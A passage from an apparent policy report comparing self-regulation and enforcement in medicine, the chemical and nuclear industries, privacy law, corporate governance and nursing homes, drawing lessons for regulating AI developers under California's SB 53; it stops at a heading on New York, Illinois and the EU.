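| Medicare imaging | Consult software before a scan | Unreliable | The doctor could ignore the advice | Many scans had no criterion |

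Mandatory guidelines have worked best when they allowed exceptions. Doctors in Norway and New York could treat an unusual patient differently without asking permission, and the worst harm occurred where computers overrode doctors' judgement. But Norway's exceptions were so easy to claim that most prescriptions were exempted from the rule.

Simplicity helped in Norway, and probably in France, where doctors readily dropped a needless second drug. But it doesn't explain all the results, because the opioid limits were just as simple and New York's protocols were complicated. Medicare's imaging rule failed because nobody could reliably detect departures from it, but departures were easiest to detect under the opioid limits, where enforcement did the most damage. Clinical agreement on a rule seems to affect how far doctors follow it more than whether they start to. Norwegian doctors more than doubled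 their use of a disputed drug but still chose another one three times out of four.

The two better results, in Norway and New York, did not depend on fines. Norway had a sanction that nobody used, and New York relied on review, reporting and publicity. This doesn't show that fines are useless, because officials in both places had powers over doctors or hospitals that they might have used if compliance had been poor.

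Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one of these features. The rules dealt with different illnesses in different health systems, and each combined several features, so there are more possible explanations than cases. Researchers would learn more by giving the same protocol to two groups of hospitals, fining departures from it in only one group, and tracking deaths in both.

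## Industry codes with and without sanctions

New York's hospitals wrote their own sepsis protocols, but the state reviewed them and collected data on deaths. In 1989 the American chemical industry adopted a safety code, Responsible Care, without similar outside checks. The industry had lost much of its public support during the 1980s, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

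Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered when careless ones had accidents. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, writes that such codes have emerged only in industries that people think lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe.

### A code that nobody enforced

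The chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The code contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. It called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. As *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out, a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

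Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

King and Lenox set out two views of industry codes without penalties. On one view, companies still improve because they feel embarrassed in front of their peers, absorb new values and learn better methods from each other. On the other, these codes attract poor performers, because joining makes them look like everyone else and gives them a member's reputation even if they don't do the work.

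To test these views, King and Lenox compared members with other American chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which plants report their own emissions, and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much each plant emitted compared with what its size and line of business would predict:

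relative emissions = actual emissions − (α + β₁·s + β₂·s²)

Here s is the plant's size, measured by its workforce. The researchers estimated α and the two β terms separately for each branch of the industry in each year, then standardised the result so that they could compare branches. A plant could therefore cut its emissions and still get a worse score if similar plants cut theirs faster.

Members did no better than non-members, and in the simpler models they improved their relative emissions more slowly. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record, but that comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a study of members alone would have made the code seem successful.

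The evidence that the code attracted poor performers is weaker. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members in 1990, as were large firms and those with well-known names. But most of these firms probably belonged to the association before it had a code, since membership grew little between 1988 and 1990. If dirtier firms had seen the code as protection, they should have rushed to join afterwards, but King and Lenox found no sign that they did. Their results fit better with existing members failing to make an effort.

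Differences between the firms that joined and those that did not may also have hidden a real benefit of the code. If the firms that joined faced the hardest clean-up problems, they might have improved slowly with or without it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but would not by itself reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

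Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. The exact figure is uncertain, because an earlier draft of the study, with fewer plants, found no statistically significant average effect. The estimate is also unreliable if companies that develop cleaner technology for plants in one state then install it in another. But neither version found that the code reduced pollution.

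The draft also found that the code had its worst effects at cleaner plants, while some of the dirtiest members partly reduced their pollution. One would expect the opposite if membership mainly sheltered bad polluters. Clean plants may have decided they had done enough, and dirty ones may have faced more pressure from other members or had more to learn from them.

Responsible Care had a better record on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) gives a main estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

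As with the inspections in California and Gujarat, safety may have improved more than pollution because accidents hurt the company itself. A code without penalties may be enough when companies mainly need advice on how to protect themselves.

Members may have benefited from the code even where their conduct did not improve. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Outsiders may have been right to feel reassured about accidents, but a company that gets this protection just by being a member has less reason to spend money on pollution control.

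### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the American Chemistry Council announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The system started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. The council says all of its more than 250 Responsible Care companies now undergo audits at their headquarters and plants and must renew their certificates every three years.

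Certification had no discernible average effect on pollution in a study of 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010. The study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), compared emissions at members' plants before and after the change with emissions at other chemical plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years, though accidents are rare enough that a study could miss a modest improvement.

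The auditors checked companies' management systems rather than their emissions. A company had to show that it set environmental goals, assigned people to pursue them and reviewed the results. It could choose modest goals, pass the audit and pollute as much as before. An AI developer could similarly pass an audit of its safety procedures while testing its models against an undemanding standard.

Responsible Care also had less left to add as regulation grew. In an earlier draft, Vidovic and colleagues report that laws and regulations covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 but 75% by 2002. They also cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Outside audits of management systems are therefore sometimes useful, though plants choose whether to seek certification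 and the keener ones may apply first.

### How nuclear operators police each other

American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Membership is voluntary, but every utility with a nuclear plant belongs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

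The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other utilities, and gives the plant a numerical grade. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections, so he has a reason to praise INPO's process.

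Chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the results. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the system works because of this pressure and harsh private criticism from peers, not because of costly penalties. The head of American Electric Power told the publication that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants. The reports are confidential, which makes it easier for operators to admit mistakes but prevents the public from checking the grades.

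Members criticized by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can also face penalties. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says insurance rates help hold members accountable, because a poor grade can raise a plant's premiums. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO can take its concerns to a company's board and force changes in leadership, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. After some members challenged INPO in its first five years, senior executives conducted a review and gave it more authority.

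The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", is the last resort of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member by the late 1990s. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Two referrals in about two decades suggest that INPO seldom needed to use this power, but chief executives knew it existed when they heard INPO's criticism. This arrangement is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with an industry body at the bottom and the state at the top.

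Nobody can say precisely how much INPO improved safety. All the utilities joined at about the same time, which leaves no American comparison group, and the government was changing its own rules after the same accident. Camacho describes a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. INPO's Jeff Place, interviewed in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), gave the utilities' own teams most of the credit for the industry's improvement.

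### Why other industries have not copied it

The White House commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, which Claims Journal reported would come in addition to strong federal regulation. INPO depends on conditions that are hard to reproduce:

- A serious accident at one plant threatens every nuclear company. Fukushima in 2011 halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and hastened Germany's exit from it.
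- There were few utilities, and regulation limited competition between them, so they lost little by sharing what they learned.
- Safety often paid. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.
- An outside regulator could close a plant.

Liability law gives the owners of American nuclear reactors a financial stake in each other's safety. If damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, the Price-Anderson Act makes the owners of other reactors contribute. The nuclear blogger Jack Devanney describes the operators as insurers of each other and claims that a plant outside the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Chemical companies did not have to pay for each other's toxic emissions under a similar arrangement.

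Chemical companies shared a reputation, but King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect a reputation by improving public relations instead of reducing pollution. King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. These programmes also tend to have impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

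The conditions are weakening in nuclear power too. Camacho found that only one of nine start-ups in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. A consultant who used to work for the NRC said that newcomers question any cost that does not directly help their profits. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's system before knowing how the government would oversee small reactors.

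Like nuclear utilities, AI developers are few and share a reputation, but they compete much harder. California can fine a large developer under SB 53, but it cannot revoke an operating licence, because developers do not need one.

### When companies kept a promise to police themselves

Some American companies promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for and report their own violations of environmental law. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied how much these promises changed conduct at industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

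Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of compliance were less likely to keep them.

An explicit threat differs from close inspection because it depends on whether a firm makes a promise. If a regulator offers a factory leniency for agreeing to check its own emissions and threatens prosecution if it refuses, the manager can remove the immediate danger by signing, whether or not she intends to do much checking. Regular inspections give her a continuing reason to check, because an inspector may find what she has missed. Inspections of competitors also reassure her that they cannot save money by breaking the rules.

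Short and Toffel argue that threats can undermine a company's own motives for policing itself, which is close to the crowding-out theory. But companies that promise only under threat may have been less willing to police themselves from the start. Regulators did not assign the threats at random, so the study cannot fully separate these explanations. The distinction matters little to a regulator choosing which promises to trust, because a promise made under threat is less reliable in both cases.

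Regulators may also remove the inspections that make promises work. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes an earlier paper by the same researchers, which found that plants that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events causing toxic pollution, and that regulators responded by scrutinizing these plants less. Both effects appeared only among plants with clean records, so regulators seem to have relaxed their scrutiny where it was fairly safe. If they had relaxed it equally for all plants that made the promise, those with poor records would have faced less scrutiny in return for a promise they did not keep.

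SB 53 sets an explicit penalty but does not provide for regular outside inspection, which is the less favourable combination. The result may not apply exactly to SB 53, because the largest AI developers had published frameworks before the law introduced fines.

### Broken privacy promises

American regulators have long punished companies for breaking privacy promises that the companies wrote themselves. For much of the internet's history, no general federal law governed what a website could do with its customers' data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, instead treated a broken privacy policy as a deceptive practice.

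A company that breaks a promise for the first time usually pays no federal fine. The FTC typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids further deception and may require a privacy programme with outside assessments. Snapchat accepted such an order in 2014 and paid nothing. It had promised users that their messages would disappear, but recipients could save them in several ways. A company that breaks an order can face a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation.

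In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million, a few hours' revenue, for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser in breach of an earlier order. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating a 2012 order. The difference shows how much discretion regulators have over the size of a fine, even once the law allows one.

A first breach can carry a fine if the company also violates a specific statute or rule, such as those on children's data. In 2023 the FTC accused GoodRx, a drug discount service, of sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising not to. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty for failing to notify users as a health data rule required, not for breaking its promise. The FTC can also seek a fine from a company that knew the agency had already ruled the same practice deceptive in a case against someone else. SB 53 is harsher in this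 respect, since it allows a fine for a first violation.

Companies can reduce the risk by promising less, which earlier sections called dilution. A policy that says a company "may share information with partners as necessary" is very hard to break. But the FTC has limited how far companies can avoid penalties by rewriting their policies. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had collected data under a promise not to rent it out, then changed the policy and rented out the data it already held. It could weaken its promise only to new customers.

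There is some evidence that privacy policies have become less useful to readers. In 2021 Ryan Amos and colleagues published an analysis of more than a million policies from over two decades. The policies had doubled in length and become harder to read, and they consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies. Lawyers writing to avoid liability could explain this, but new laws requiring more disclosure would also make policies longer.

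Length is a poor measure of vagueness. In 2016, Joel Reidenberg and colleagues developed a better one, which scores policies by their use of words such as "may", "generally" and "as necessary". To show that enforcement causes vagueness, a researcher would need to find that after the FTC punished a company, these scores rose more at similar companies than at companies that faced less risk. Without such a comparison, the claim that deception law led companies to make vaguer promises is plausible but unproven.

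### Comply or explain

Since the early 1990s, listed companies in Britain have had to state each year whether they follow a national code of corporate governance and to explain any departure. Under the code, for example, one person should not be both chair and chief executive. A company may lawfully combine the two jobs, but the stock market's listing rules require it to give its reasons.

The UK's corporate governance code lets companies depart from its provisions if they explain why, and shareholders judge the reasons. In 2008 the retailer Marks & Spencer went against the code by making its chief executive, Stuart Rose, executive chairman. It said this would help it arrange his succession. Many investors objected, but the company kept the arrangement and paid no fine.

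This system gives companies less reason to weaken the code, because an outside body, the Financial Reporting Council, maintains it and a company with unusual needs can depart from it openly. Norway's rule on blood pressure drugs gave doctors a similar freedom, though most prescriptions remained exceptions to the rule.

British companies have mostly chosen to comply with the code. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that compliance rose over the period. Companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations with little detail about their own circumstances. A company might write that its board considered the arrangement appropriate, without saying why. The Financial Reporting Council has repeatedly criticised such explanations.

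Poor explanations persist partly because shareholders have limited time and may not care about governance while profits are good. If investors treat every departure as a fault, a company may also find it safer to comply with a provision that does not suit it. In related work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons of their own performed better than the rest, including those that complied in full. Success may have given these companies the confidence to depart, so the finding does not prove that departing helped them. But an investor who ranked companies only by compliance would have marked down some of the best performers.

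## Whether professionals see guidelines as quality or cost control

British companies know what the governance code is for, but doctors often have to guess whether a new prescribing rule is meant to improve care or save money. French doctors had reason to suspect that the RMOs were meant to save money, because the rules were part of a plan to control spending. Researchers have asked doctors in many countries what they think guidelines are for, but have less often checked whether the answers predict how those doctors treat patients.

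### What doctors think guidelines are for

*Clinicians' attitudes to clinical practice guidelines* (Farquhar, Kofa and Slutsky, 2002) pooled 30 surveys from 1990 to 2000, with 11,611 responses, mostly from doctors. Larger surveys counted for more in the averages.

| Statement about guidelines | Share who agreed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They are a helpful source of advice | 75% | 66–83% |
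| Their purpose is to improve care | 70% | 60–80% |
| Their purpose is to cut costs | 53% | 39–66% |
| They will increase lawsuits or disciplinary action | 41% | 32–49% |
| They reduce doctors' autonomy and oversimplify medicine | 34% | 22–47% |
| They are too rigid for individual patients | 30% | 23–36% |

It is uncertain whether most doctors saw guidelines as a way to cut costs. Only 13 of the 30 surveys included the question, and their wording varied. The median share of doctors who agreed was 46%, while the average was 53%. Opinions did not differ significantly between the United States and other countries, or between the early and late 1990s. The review covered only surveys published in English, and none came from France, so it cannot show how the French fines affected doctors' attitudes.

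The shares for quality and cost add up to more than 100%, which suggests that many doctors believed guidelines served both purposes. *Clinicians’ attitudes and perceived barriers and facilitators to cancer treatment* (Bierbaum, Rapport and colleagues, 2020), a later review of 15 studies of guidelines on treating cancer, gives firmer evidence. In an American survey of doctors who treat breast cancer, 51% thought that guidelines were intended to minimise costs and at least 89% thought that they were intended to improve care, so at least 40% must have believed both.

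In two Australian surveys in the same review, only 12% and 17% of clinicians worried that guidelines were meant to cut costs. Bierbaum and colleagues list this concern as a barrier to following guidelines, but list the American doctors' very similar belief as something that helps. A doctor who says that a guideline is meant to save money may therefore be criticizing it or approving of it.

Many doctors also expect guidelines to be used against them. Farquhar and colleagues considered this fear exaggerated, since guidelines were relevant or pivotal to proving negligence in fewer than 7% of American malpractice cases. In three of the cancer surveys, 33% to 45% of clinicians worried that guidelines would expose them to lawsuits, but 41% to 54% thought that following a guideline would help them defend against one.

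### Open and hidden cost motives

Carlsen and Norheim (2008), in *What lies beneath it all?*, interviewed 27 Norwegian family doctors in six groups. The doctors distrusted guidelines mainly because they suspected that officials had put savings ahead of patients without admitting it. They were willing to accept rationing if the authorities were open about it. One doctor thought it reasonable for the state to say that it could not afford everything, but worried about guidelines with "an underlying agenda which we don't get to see".

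Some of the doctors accepted that cost should count but doubted the calculations. One complained that they left out the extra time doctors would spend switching patients to cheaper drugs. Another resented saving the state money on one drug when drug companies could lobby parliament to pay for a different one that had little effect.

Other clinicians also accept some responsibility for costs. In the American survey *Practice variation and practice guidelines*, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants gave an average score of 5.2 out of 6 to the statement that clinicians have a responsibility to reduce the cost of care. Of those who answered, 94% said they depended on guidelines. However, agreeing with a general duty is easier than accepting a specific rule that denies a patient a drug.

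Attitudes to cost also vary between similar countries. Carlsen and Kjellberg (2010), in *Guidelines; from foe to friend?*, repeated the Norwegian interviews with 18 family doctors in Denmark. The two groups agreed on most things. Their most important difference was over guidelines that took economic evaluations into account. Suspicion of such guidelines therefore seems to depend partly on how a country's health system introduces them, as well as on what doctors everywhere believe about their work.

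Carlsen and Norheim describe an earlier review, led by Carlsen, which separated rules that restrict treatment from guidelines that encourage good practice even if it costs more. Doctors associate the restrictive rules with rationing, and resist the two types for different reasons. Following a restrictive rule may mean refusing a patient who expects a scan or a drug, while following advice to do more may mean finding the time or persuading a reluctant patient to take another pill. The Norwegian doctors talked more about the difficulty of refusing patients, although a few said that they cited guidelines to avoid taking sole responsibility for an unpopular refusal.

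Doctors' attitudes to cost-saving guidelines also seemed to influence their patients. One doctor said that when a cheaper drug was just as good, he told patients he had been asked to use it to save a couple of million kroner a year, and they accepted this. Another found Norway's thiazide rule a nuisance and thought her patients noticed. She said they then got the side effects they expected, and she could switch them to another drug.

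The Norwegian study of the thiazide rule measured which drug patients received first, so it would have counted this doctor as complying. If many doctors behaved like her, the rule changed treatment less than the compliance figures suggest, but one remark in a group interview cannot show how common this was.

### Who wrote the guideline, and who can override it

Doctors trust guidelines more when they trust the people who wrote or endorsed them. In *Canadian physicians' attitudes about and preferences regarding clinical practice guidelines*, 78% of respondents said endorsement by respected colleagues was very important in deciding whether to adopt a guideline, and 62% said the same of endorsement by major organisations. The Norwegian doctors all trusted guidelines written by other family doctors, who they believed had no financial motive and understood their working day. One of them threw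 away unread anything a drug company had paid for, and said much the same applied to some guidelines from the state.

Doctors do not always trust guidelines written by other doctors. Durand-Zaleski and Philip (2001), in *SOR Project*, cite a survey in which French specialists were reluctant to accept evidence from a group of other specialists. The French cancer centres therefore included every relevant specialty when writing their treatment guidelines, so that surgeons would not have to follow rules drafted by radiotherapists. Durand-Zaleski and Philip also warn that doctors often regard "quality of care" as "cost containment in disguise", and recommend that guidelines aim at better results for patients. Philip worked on the project they describe, so their account of its strengths is not independent.

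Letting peers write guidelines also has drawbacks. Thoonsen, Gans and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide guideline implementation*, interviewed 35 representatives of 24 Dutch organisations that write, approve or promote guidelines. The representatives said that doctors accept guidelines more readily when their peers develop them, but that committees sometimes word recommendations vaguely to protect professional autonomy and to avoid being held accountable by their peers. This is close to dilution, since the committee members belong to the profession that has to follow the guidelines.

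Dutch law expects doctors to follow guidelines but lets them depart for valid medical reasons. Cancer specialists in the studies that Bierbaum and colleagues reviewed also wanted to remain free to adapt guidelines to each patient. A right to depart protects patients whose circumstances the guideline writers did not foresee, and it shows doctors that the writers still trust their judgement. It also weakens the suspicion that guidelines serve a hidden budget target, because an official determined to save money would have little reason to allow exceptions.

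Sweden has tried to win acceptance for guidelines that consider cost openly. Fredriksson, Blomqvist and Winblad (2014), in *Recentralizing healthcare through evidence-based guidelines*, describe how a government agency ranks treatments from 1 to 10 by the severity of the illness and the treatment's benefit and cost-effectiveness. Of ten recommendations that the agency highlighted in its stroke guideline, four saved money and six raised costs, at least at first. An agency that sometimes tells hospitals to spend more can more easily persuade doctors that it isn't only trying to save money.

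The Swedish guidelines are not legally binding, but official documents call them "strongly directing", and the agency publishes how well each region follows them. Fredriksson and colleagues cite a report that orthopaedic surgeons thought it very important to comply with the national guidelines, in contrast to political reforms such as a waiting-time guarantee. Their study used only official documents, which show how the agency wanted doctors to see the guidelines. The surgeons' reported views are the study's only direct sign that the approach worked.

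### Making a guideline mandatory

Some doctors want guidelines to be compulsory. For *Physicians’ perceptions and preferences for implementing venous thromboembolism (VTE) clinical practice guidelines*, Abboud, Abdel Rahman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 doctors at one large hospital about preventing blood clots. Under the guideline, doctors were meant to score each patient's risk and prescribe accordingly. Many thought that a mandatory hospital policy would help, and one suggested including compliance in performance reviews.

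The only two consultants in the study opposed a mandatory policy, and one said that compulsion makes doctors feel "you are taking away their autonomy". Senior doctors have more autonomy to lose, and their opposition could matter more than one would expect from two people, because junior doctors said they sometimes changed a prescription after talking to a senior. The juniors' support for a mandatory policy may also be overstated, since the interviewer held a position at the organisation.

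Nearly all the doctors in this study believed that the guideline prevented clots. They saw lower costs for the hospital and the patient as another benefit. A mandatory policy is easier to support in this situation than when doctors suspect that its real aim is to save money.

Doctors are less enthusiastic about fines. In a survey of 195 Australian surgeons that Bierbaum and colleagues include, 38% thought that financial penalties for surgeons who ignored guidelines would be effective, while 54% favoured auditing surgeons and telling them the results. The question was whether penalties would work, so the answers don't show how many surgeons considered them fair.

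Legal risk can lead doctors to follow a guideline even when they doubt that it suits the patient. Australian cancer clinicians interviewed for *Clinical practice guideline adherence in oncology* said that lawsuits were rare but that the possibility of one was a strong incentive to comply. They also worried that doctors who followed guidelines out of fear might not give patients the best treatment, a problem that also arose when American doctors cut opioid doses.

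The Dutch representatives listed legal pressure among the things that help get guidelines used. Doctors may have to justify a departure to a disciplinary board after a complaint, and the health inspectorate can push hospitals to adopt a guideline. But most of these representatives worked for bodies that want doctors to follow guidelines, so their approval is weak evidence of how doctors feel about being inspected.

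None of these studies questioned the same doctors before and after an authority introduced a penalty, so it is hard to tell whether fines make doctors suspicious or authorities resort to fines where doctors are already suspicious. Repeating a survey is practical. *Changes in Practitioners’ Attitudes toward the Recommendations for Clinical Questions* describes how researchers in Japan asked practitioners about the recommendations in a gout guideline in 2018 and again in 2020. Similar surveys in France in 1993 and 1995 could have shown how the RMOs affected doctors' opinion of guidelines.

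### Whether attitudes predict what doctors do

Approval of guidelines in general poorly predicts whether doctors use them. The Canadian doctors were mostly positive about guidelines but had not used them much in their practices. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that negative attitudes were not the major barrier to using them. However, they excluded surveys that dealt only with a specific guideline, and a doctor who approves of guidelines in general may still reject the one that affects her patients.

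Opinions about a specific recommendation seem to matter more. In a survey of 157 Australian clinicians who treat prostate cancer, positive attitudes to the recommendations strongly predicted whether clinicians followed them. *Determinants of clinical practice guidelines’ utilization for the management of musculoskeletal disorders*, a review of research on conditions such as back pain, cites nine studies to support its finding that clinicians who felt frustrated, anxious or less autonomous when using guidelines were less likely to use them. These links do not prove that attitudes cause behaviour, because clinicians who already ignore a guideline may criticise it to justify themselves.

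*Why don't physicians follow clinical practice guidelines?* (Cabana and others, 1999) reviewed the reasons doctors give for not following guidelines. It found 68 examples about whether doctors agreed with the guideline, 62 about outside obstacles, 31 about whether they knew of it, and only three about motivation. These counts partly reflect what researchers chose to ask about, so they do not rank the barriers by importance. Still, fining a doctor who has never heard of a guideline, or who lacks the equipment to follow it, would punish her without removing the obstacle.

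Doctors' reports of their own behaviour are unreliable too. Some doctors in the clot study said they assessed every patient, then admitted under further questioning that they did not. A questionnaire would have recorded only the first answer. Group interviews, by contrast, can overstate discontent, because one doctor's complaint can encourage others. *Scanning for satisfaction or digging for dismay?* compared the two methods by turning statements from the Norwegian group interviews into a survey. Only 11 of the 93 doctors' groups invited to those interviews had responded, and doctors with strong opinions may have been keener to take part.

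### Nursing homes and price-fixing

Research on Australian nursing homes avoided some of these problems by comparing managers' attitudes with inspectors' ratings. In the late 1980s, government teams began checking homes against 31 standards, covering areas such as residents' health, privacy and freedom of choice. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite interviewed the managers of 410 homes and tracked each home's compliance to the next inspection, about two years later.

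The managers' beliefs about the severity of penalties had little connection with how well their homes complied, and there was limited evidence that the perceived chance of detection by the government mattered. The inspectors' treatment of managers predicted compliance better. Compliance improved after visits by teams that believed in clearly disapproving of bad care while treating the manager with respect, and fell by a similar amount after visits by teams whose disapproval humiliated managers. Homes also complied better later when managers felt that inspectors had trusted them.

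These results fit Tyler's theory that respectful treatment encourages people to obey, but Makkai and Braithwaite's separate measures of fair procedure fit it less well. They measured several aspects, including consistency, impartiality and the chance to correct mistakes, and only managers' sense of control over the process clearly predicted later compliance. A manager could therefore think an inspection unfair in several ways and still run a home that met the standards.

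Nobody assigned inspectors to homes at random, so regional differences might explain part of the results. Inspectors might also have been friendlier to managers who seemed likely to improve. The inspectors also gave the ratings, and a respectful team might have been more generous on its next visit. The study's main comparison did not, however, rely on managers rating themselves.

Resentment can also affect the regulator. In 2006, the legal scholar Christine Parker published a study of how Australia's competition authority enforced the law against price-fixing. She started from a problem with fines that the American lawyer John Coffee had called the deterrence trap. If a group of companies gains $10 million from fixing prices and has a 10% chance of being caught, only a fine above $100 million would deter it. The companies may be unable to pay that much without closing factories and hurting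 innocent workers.

A regulator can try to persuade companies that price-fixing is morally wrong, so that fewer of them need deterring. Parker found that this could backfire. Some business people saw their offences as technical breaches and thought the heavy penalties and bad publicity were unjust. They were angry at the regulator, and business groups lobbied politicians to restrain it. But if the regulator had played down the moral issue to avoid this conflict, companies could have treated the fine as a business cost. Parker called this dilemma the compliance trap, and argued that a regulator cannot escape it without political support for the view that the offence is serious.

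Companies that have just paid a large fine have an obvious reason to call it unjust, so their complaints are weak evidence that it was. They may also stop fixing prices and still resent the authority. That resentment still matters if it leads politicians to weaken the law or cut the regulator's budget. Norwegian doctors who disliked the thiazide rule could protest to the health minister, but large companies usually have more money and lawyers to fight a regulator.

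## What AI law punishes and how it has been enforced

In 2024, before California could fine them, several large AI developers opposed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required outside audits and an emergency shutdown switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 was a compromise that required transparency instead of regulatory control, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

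SB 53 also sets smaller penalties than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have capped them at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer that had spent $500 million on computing would have risked a $50 million penalty for its first violation under SB 1047, whereas it risks $1 million under SB 53.

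### Who the Californian law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Only large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

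The state can seek a penalty from a large developer for any of these:

- failing to publish or submit a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

SB 53's penalty clause does not cover smaller developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model would have to report a serious incident, but the law sets no fine for failing to report one. The Office of Emergency Services cannot impose fines. The Attorney General has to sue, and a court then sets the amount based on the violation's severity.

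A developer would violate the Act if its framework omitted one of the ten required topics, such as cybersecurity. But setting its danger thresholds far too high would probably not violate the Act, as long as the developer described them.

The Act gives a developer 30 days to publish a change to its framework but does not specify when the new version takes effect. Suppose a developer drops a test from its framework on 1 June, releases a model on 2 June without running the test, and publishes the new framework on 30 June. The developer could argue that it followed the framework in force on 2 June. The Attorney General could reply that the Act requires developers to comply with a published framework, and that the only version published by then still required the test.

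A developer's own staff may be the state's best source of evidence that it has violated its framework. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the Act forbids retaliation against them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full versions for five years, so investigators could ask for them.

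Incident reports and employee reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027. Researchers could not use these summaries to calculate how often any one company broke its framework.

SB 53 was intended in large part to gather information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs better ways to check these claims and fuller information about serious incidents.

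### New York, Illinois and the European Union

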